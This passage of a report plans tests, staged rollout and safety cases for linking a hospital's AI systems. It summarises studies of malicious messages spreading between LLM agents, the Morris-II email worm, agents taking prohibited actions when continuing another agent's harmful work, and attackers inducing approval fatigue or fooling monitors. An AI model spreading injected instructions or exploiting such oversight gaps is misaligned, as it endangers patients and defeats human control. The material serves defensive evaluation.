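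A message advocating AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea to the rest.

A second experiment used a chain of up to ten meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting, the agents kept their files but no memory of the conversation. Some messages survived the whole chain, but their content often changed along the way. A message about American dominance became one about the computers the agents ran on. A gateway that searched for the original wording would miss these later versions.

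A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. That is encouraging, but the hospital shouldn't rely on a warning where it can remove the route by which messages spread. The messages in the chain survived from one session to the next because the agents could write files, and the hospital's two general models can't.

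An older experiment with email assistants, known as Morris-II, more closely resembles the hospital's poisoned letter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment's test system, which researchers built from 2,000 emails belonging to 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five messages written by an affected assistant compromised a new assistant. Over 20 steps, the success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the researchers showed that such spread is possible but did not measure a real outbreak.

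A system that behaves well alone may still cause harm when it takes over work from another system. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested four models on 20 scenarios in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (September 2026). The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they were given another agent's half-finished harmful work to continue. Those higher rates were 5 to 45 percentage points above the rates when the models were asked directly for the same harm. Each scenario was run only once, so 5% is a single case, and the harmful work came from a model modified to refuse less. Even so, the gap is large enough that testing each system only on clean inputs would be a serious omission.

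Whether an injection dies out depends on how many new systems each compromised one goes on to compromise. If each reaches three others and succeeds half the time, the average is:

3 × 0.5 = 1.5

One compromised system leads to 1.5 new ones in the next round, 2.25 in the round after that, and about 7.6 in the fifth. A gateway that stops 60% of these attempts lets through 40%:

3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

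Each round is now smaller than the last, and the spread dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 systems, including the first. Stopping just over a third of the attempts would be enough to bring the average number of other systems that each affected system spreads to below 1. But adding links can make the same safeguard fail. If each system could reach six others, the 60% gateway would no longer be enough, because that average would be 1.2.

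Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts. If each contact succeeds with probability p, the spread tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/p others. In Wu, Ying and colleagues' model, how many others a compromised system reaches also depends on how long it stays active, so closing links quickly helps limit the spread. They caution that the results of a single handover aren't enough to work out the average number reached in a real system.

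These are averages, so a spreading attack can still die out by chance. With three contacts and a 50% chance of spreading to each, the probability x that the attack dies out satisfies x = (½ + ½x)³, which gives about 24%. One planted message that fails to spread is therefore weak evidence of safety, and testers need to repeat the attempt many times.

The calculation also assumes that there are always more systems to reach. The hospital has only two language models, and neither can send text to the other as long as the gateway works, so the average is zero. That would change if the summariser wrote discharge letters that other hospitals' models read.

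### How far the results apply to narrow models

All these experiments used language models, so they are mainly relevant to the note summariser and the pharmacy orderer. The scan reader and the dose calculator can't follow written instructions and never refuse requests, so the findings about injections and refusals don't apply to them.

Narrow models are probably worse than general ones at noticing another system's honest mistakes, which makes the gateway's comparisons more important. The dose calculator accepts any weight within the allowed range, even one that is odd for the patient. A language model that read "frail, eats little" might question a weight of 180 kilograms, but nobody should rely on it to do so.

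They are much easier to test, though. The dose calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, so testers can run it across the full range of weights and kidney results and compare every dose with the published guidance. Testers can't do that with the summariser, because nobody can list all the letters it might receive.

### The hospital's test plan

The hospital should test each system alone, then each permitted pair, and then all the systems together. If it started with all of them, it would have trouble finding where a fault got through. Because the links between systems are fixed, the hospital has only a short list of groups to test.

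| Stage | What testers plant | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each system alone | Blurred scans, contradictory letters, impossible weights | How often the output is wrong, and whether the system stops when a fact is missing |
| Scan reader and dose calculator | A finding attached to the wrong patient | Whether the gateway or a person notices before there is a dose |
| Ward database and dose calculator | A weight in pounds in the kilogram field | How many wrong doses result |
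| Note summariser and dose calculator | A letter with a hidden instruction and a harmless marker phrase | Whether the phrase leaves the summariser, and whether any fact changes |
| Dose calculator and pharmacy orderer | An order that differs from the approved dose | Whether the gateway blocks it |
| Pharmacy orderer and note summariser | A mistaken order in the patient record | Whether later cases treat it as an established medicine |
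| The whole system | Each of these faults in turn, then again with one system switched off | How many systems act on the fault, whether it reaches an order, and how long staff take to stop it |

Testers should also plant faults in the gateway, such as a wrong conversion factor, because of its central position. They should try links that the design forbids, too.

As in the checks for isolation, each test needs matching runs without the fault. The number of runs also matters. If 300 attempts produce no failures, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If they run only 30 attempts without a failure, that limit rises to about 10%.

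The tests should use invented patients and a pharmacy system that can't release real drugs. The test copies must also be separate from each other. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that two supposedly separate containers, set up with the default settings of a tool called mini-SWE-agent, could exchange data over a shared network. A leak like that could make a fault appear in a run where nobody planted it.

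A system that blocked everything would pass most of these tests, so the hospital must also count how many normal cases finish properly and on time. In tests by Xie and colleagues, one existing safeguard kept false claims out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of false claims.

Finally, staff should work through the same faults with the isolated systems after those systems have been repaired. The planted cases should be mixed with ordinary ones, because people pay closer attention when they know a test is under way.

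In an invented example, testers plant the weight-in-pounds error in 100 records, 70 of which contain an earlier weight. The gateway catches those 70 errors. The other 30 lead to doses more than twice the right amount, and pharmacists notice 18 of them, so 12 reach an order. With the isolated systems, doctors and pharmacists together miss 9 of the 100 errors.

The difference between 12 and 9 could easily be due to chance, but the test did reveal the gap for new patients. The hospital could require a second weighing for anyone without an earlier weight. If that caught 25 of the 30 errors and pharmacists still missed two in five of the rest, two errors would reach an order instead of 12. The hospital would still need to repeat the test, preferably on several hundred records, because nurses might type the first figure again instead of reweighing the patient.

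## Deciding whether to connect the systems and keeping them safe in use

Neither arrangement clearly did better with the planted weight errors, and the hospital also has to consider hidden instructions, leaks and unapproved orders. It needs to set out its reasoning so that other people can check it for mistakes. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting.

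According to Clymer and colleagues, six industries in the UK use safety cases. They adapted the method for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, but their six steps also suit a hospital:

1. Describe the whole system and the decision. The hospital wants to use its four AI systems, the gateway and the five links for adults who need a blood thinner. The description includes the staff.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as a dangerous dose or a leaked diagnosis.
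3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't reach the gateway's machine.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse.
5. Assess the harm that each part could do alone.
6. Assess the harm that the parts could do through their effects on each other.

Suppliers can help with step 5, but the hospital will probably have to do step 6 itself, because no supplier sees the whole system.

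Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause harm: it is unable to do so in any setting (inability), it can't get past the restrictions around it (control), it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or a credible AI adviser judges it safe (deference). The hospital needs only the first two arguments. Its scan reader can't order a drug on any computer, with or without a gateway. The two general models might be able to, so the argument for their safety depends on the controls.

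A control argument assumes that the model or its user follows the best available plan for causing harm. To test the system under this assumption, an engineer can take the note summariser's place on its link and try to get a dangerous dose approved by sending any values the fields allow.

### The hospital's case

The hospital's main claim is that connecting the systems would harm patients no more than leaving them isolated after repairs. This claim depends on five smaller claims.

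| Claim about the gated arrangement | Evidence | How isolation compares |
|---|---|---|
| The systems affect each other only through the five links | Engineers try every other route they can think of | Fewer routes to check, but staff may paste text or write scripts |
| No planted instruction passes from one model to the other | Fixed fields; testers look for a marker phrase | Similar, once fixed fields replace the comment box |
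| No more wrong doses reach patients than before | Staff work through the same planted errors both ways | Nine of 100 planted weight errors got through, against 12 in the gated arrangement |
| The orderer can't order a drug without a pharmacist's approval | Engineers read the gateway's code and try to place unapproved orders | The pharmacist enters each order herself |
| Staff can cut any link and carry on by hand | Unannounced drills | No links to cut, and staff stay in practice |

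Isolation does at least as well on most of these. The hospital should therefore connect the systems only if the tests show that doing so reduces wrong doses or shortens waits.

Clymer and colleagues rate isolation highly as a safety argument because it needs no new research and is potentially strong enough to bring the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level without other arguments. They rate its scalability lower, as weak in one place and moderate in another, because most intellectual work requires contact with the world, so an isolated system can't do it. The ratings concern catastrophes and don't measure how often ordinary errors occur, such as a doctor mistyping a weight.

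The case is also weaker than any one of its five claims, because it needs all of them to be true. If the hospital is 95% confident in each claim and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 77% confident that all five are true.

People who write a safety case usually want approval, and may leave out a danger that the reviewers also overlook. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. The term comes from an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The hospital could ask pharmacists and security staff from another hospital to write the risk case, and have people who didn't work on the project weigh it against the safety case.

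### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose that the hospital runs 3,000 trial cases and no dangerous dose gets through. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a result this good is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and any repair that changed the system would require a new set of trials.

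A limit of 0.1% still allows three or four dangerous doses a year at ten orders a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases with no dangerous dose, or 82 years of orders.

The limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use. The 3,000 trials might consist of 100 letters that the summariser read 30 times each. If failures depend mainly on the letter, the effective number of trials is closer to 100, and the limit is about 3%. If none of the test patients was on dialysis, the result is very weak evidence about patients who are.

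Clymer and colleagues want more severe outcomes to have lower acceptable probabilities, as in aviation. But very low probabilities are the hardest to confirm by testing, so for the worst outcomes the hospital also needs an argument based on the design. For example, the part of the gateway that compares an order with the approved dose could be short enough for two engineers to check line by line.

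Several safeguards together can also look stronger than they are. Suppose that the gateway, a checking model from another supplier and the pharmacist each miss 10% of dangerous doses. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three 5% of the time, and that they work as before the rest of the time. The share becomes:

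0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

A laboratory result filed under the wrong patient could be such a cause, because all three safeguards would check the dose against the same wrong result. Halving each safeguard's own miss rate would reduce the total only to 5.0%, while making the shared cause half as common would reduce it to 2.6%. The hospital would therefore gain more from adding a check that uses different information, such as asking the patient about her kidneys, than from improving its three existing safeguards.

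Clymer and colleagues list other shared causes, including similar training data and a single malicious input that misleads both a model and its monitor. They think developers can readily measure whether efforts to make monitors' mistakes less alike have worked. The hospital would do this by giving all three safeguards the same planted errors and counting how often they all fail on the same one.

### Connecting the systems in stages

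Daily work will differ from the tests, so the hospital should connect the systems gradually. The numbers in the table are examples.

| Stage | What changes | Advance if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded outputs only | A copy of the gated arrangement processes real cases, but staff don't use its results | The gateway passes no dangerous dose in 3,000 cases | The copy slows the live systems or exposes records |
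| 2. One-way links | Findings and patient facts go straight to the dose calculator; a pharmacist enters the order | Over six months, no more planted errors get through than by hand | A pharmacist approves a dangerous dose, or a message arrives by an unlisted route |
| 3. Two-way links | The orderer also writes draft orders in the patient record, which the summariser reads; a pharmacist still places the orders | In 500 test cases, no unconfirmed draft affects a later dose | The summariser reports an unconfirmed draft as a current medicine |
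| 4. Actions | The orderer places orders that a pharmacist has approved | Each new drug or patient group starts again at stage 1 | An order differs from the approved dose or lacks approval |

Each link in the third stage still runs one way, but together the links form a loop through the patient record. Testing the loop before the orderer can release a drug gives the hospital a chance to find errors that compound each time around the loop.

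At ten orders a day, the 3,000 cases in the first stage would take 300 days with new patients alone. The hospital could run most of them from old records in much less time. But old records won't show what happens when a laboratory result arrives late, so the copy should also run alongside the staff for a month or two.

People who have read the evidence should decide whether to advance, while going back should be automatic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar approach from Amazon Web Services, in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some autonomy after a security event.

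Clymer and colleagues point out that the early stages of a gradual deployment may give no warning of failures with a shared cause, because these may all happen at once. If systems fail independently, developers can see failures become more common before several coincide.

The hospital might also decide to stop at the second stage. One-way links already remove two of the three waits between the scan and the drug, and the third remains as long as a pharmacist has to approve the dose. Letting the orderer act would only save the pharmacist from typing in a drug, an amount and a schedule. That would prevent some typing errors, but it seems a small gain in return for giving a general model the power to release drugs.

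### Identities and separate channels

Once the systems are in use, staff need to know which one did what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared infrastructure outside the agents that would shape how the agents interact with the world. The paper compares this to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. One proposal is an agent ID, which identifies a particular running copy of an agent and links to information about it, such as the tools it may use. Another is to link each agent to a legally responsible person or company, whose name need not be public.

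At the hospital, every message could carry an ID that records the system, its version, its current instructions and the staff member responsible for it. If the summariser began to miss allergies after an update on Tuesday, staff could find every dose that relied on the new version. Without the ID, they might have to recheck every patient treated that week.

Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Recognition is easy while one hospital runs all the systems. It would be harder if the summariser received messages from another hospital's agents, because the two hospitals would first have to agree on a common form of ID.

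They also propose agent channels, which keep agents' traffic with a digital service separate from all other traffic. The pharmacy software could have one entry point for the AI orderer and another for staff. The hospital could then suspend the orderer's channel while doctors continued to order drugs. If the orderer used a doctor's login instead, suspending it would lock the doctor out, and investigators couldn't easily tell the AI's orders from the doctor's.

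### Circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, which would automatically slow or stop activity when some measurement passes a limit. A trigger might be a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group using an unusual share of the computing power. The response could range from slowing particular agents to pausing everything inessential. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

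Limits that are too low cause needless stops. If the hospital averages ten orders a day and orders arrive independently, a breaker that trips at the 15th order of the day would trip by chance on about 30 days a year. One that trips at the 20th would do so about once a year, but it could let through nine unnecessary orders on an ordinary day. The hospital could add more specific triggers, such as three identical doses in an hour or a sudden rise in the average dose.

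The response should also be proportionate to the problem. A single order might be held if its dose is unusual, a series of unusual doses might be reason to close the link from the dose calculator, and a fault in the gateway should lead to closing every link.

Shutting off a link doesn't cancel orders that have already gone through. The Singapore Consensus therefore also covers ways to reverse an agent's actions. The hospital can cancel an order until a nurse gives the drug, so the breaker should immediately send the wards a list of recent orders that may be wrong.

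How the hospital responds to a failed attack also affects the risk from the next one. Suppose that each malicious letter has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the hospital merely deletes the letters it catches, an attacker who sends 50 has a 64% chance of at least one success. If it closes the summariser's link after the first one it catches, and reopens it only after fixing the weakness, a formula from Clymer and colleagues gives the chance that an attack succeeds first:

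0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 0.06, or 6%

The formula treats the attempts as independent. A real attacker might learn from the letters that failed unnoticed, which would make the risk higher.

### Updates and new uses

A safety case applies to the versions the hospital tested. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and withdrawing approval as soon as new evidence invalidates the case. The Singapore Consensus recommends that model developers announce material changes, such as further training, and that operators renew an agent's credentials when its model changes.

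After each update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have a pharmacist examine every difference. The updated system and the links that depend on it should return to the first stage. However, frequent updates could prevent the hospital from ever collecting enough evidence. If the supplier changed the summariser every month, the hospital would see only about 300 new cases with each version. Even if none failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 1%, ten times as high as after 3,000 cases. The hospital should insist on the right to postpone updates. If a security fix can't wait, the hospital can install it, close the summariser's link and have staff carry the results while it repeats the tests.

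The systems' behaviour can also change even when nobody has updated a model. Staff should compare recent messages with those from the test period and watch for the signs of new collective capability described earlier. In a hospital, the most likely source of a new capability is probably a doctor who finds a new use for the systems. She might start using the calculator's doses for patients with an irregular heartbeat, who often need the same drugs. This may work well, but the safety case doesn't cover it, so the gateway should reject findings outside the approved use.

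### When people can't keep up

Suppose the gateway handles 2,000 messages a day, of which two are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong messages, but also 2% of the correct ones. Staff would see about 42 alerts a day, and only one in 26 would be real. After a few weeks, many of them would stop looking closely at the alerts.

In responses to a US government consultation that the Singapore Consensus cites, Anthropic and Perplexity identified this "approval fatigue" as a weakness of human oversight. In Anthropic's own measurements, however, experienced users of its agents approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agents more often. This suggests that people may change how they supervise as they gain experience, rather than simply supervising less. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to induce approval fatigue deliberately.

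Singapore's guidance asks for human approval of actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or that cross a limit the user has set. Blood thinner orders are high-stakes, so the pharmacist should still see every one. But she doesn't need to see the gateway's other alerts on the same screen. A technician could handle formatting errors, and a nurse could handle missing weights.

The hospital can measure whether she is still paying attention by adding two deliberately wrong doses to her queue each week. The gateway would block these doses even if she approved them. This would give about 100 results a year. If she began to miss more of them, the hospital should reduce the number of orders she reviews before blaming her.

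### What official guidance asks for

The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, includes a companion report that summarises guidance on AI agents from several governments and standards bodies. The table lists the parts most relevant to connected systems.

| Source of the guidance | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Minimal permissions, an identity for each agent, human approval at defined points, and checks that agents still work as expected after deployment |
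| EU AI Act, once its rules for high-risk systems apply | Automatic logs, a way for people to stop the system or override its output, and protection against harmful feedback in systems that keep learning |
| China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 | Operating logs, plus circuit breakers and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Security tests that keep up with new ways of hijacking agents; work on agent standards is continuing |
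| Joint guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies | Attention to cascading failures and unexpected behaviour when agents interact |

These sources overlap a good deal, and the hospital's design already includes much of what they contain. But their legal force differs. The EU AI Act is law, Singapore's framework is guidance, and TC260 is still drafting its specification for agent safety.

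The companion report calls its findings exploratory and says that methods for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for permissions or logs. It advises operators to test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests. It covers agents that malfunction, are misused or are compromised, but not agents that work as designed while pursuing harmful goals.

The report concerns general-purpose agents, so at the hospital it applies mainly to the note summariser and the pharmacy orderer. It recommends controls but gives no acceptable number of wrong doses, so even if the hospital adopted every control, it would still need to do its own comparison of the connected and isolated systems.
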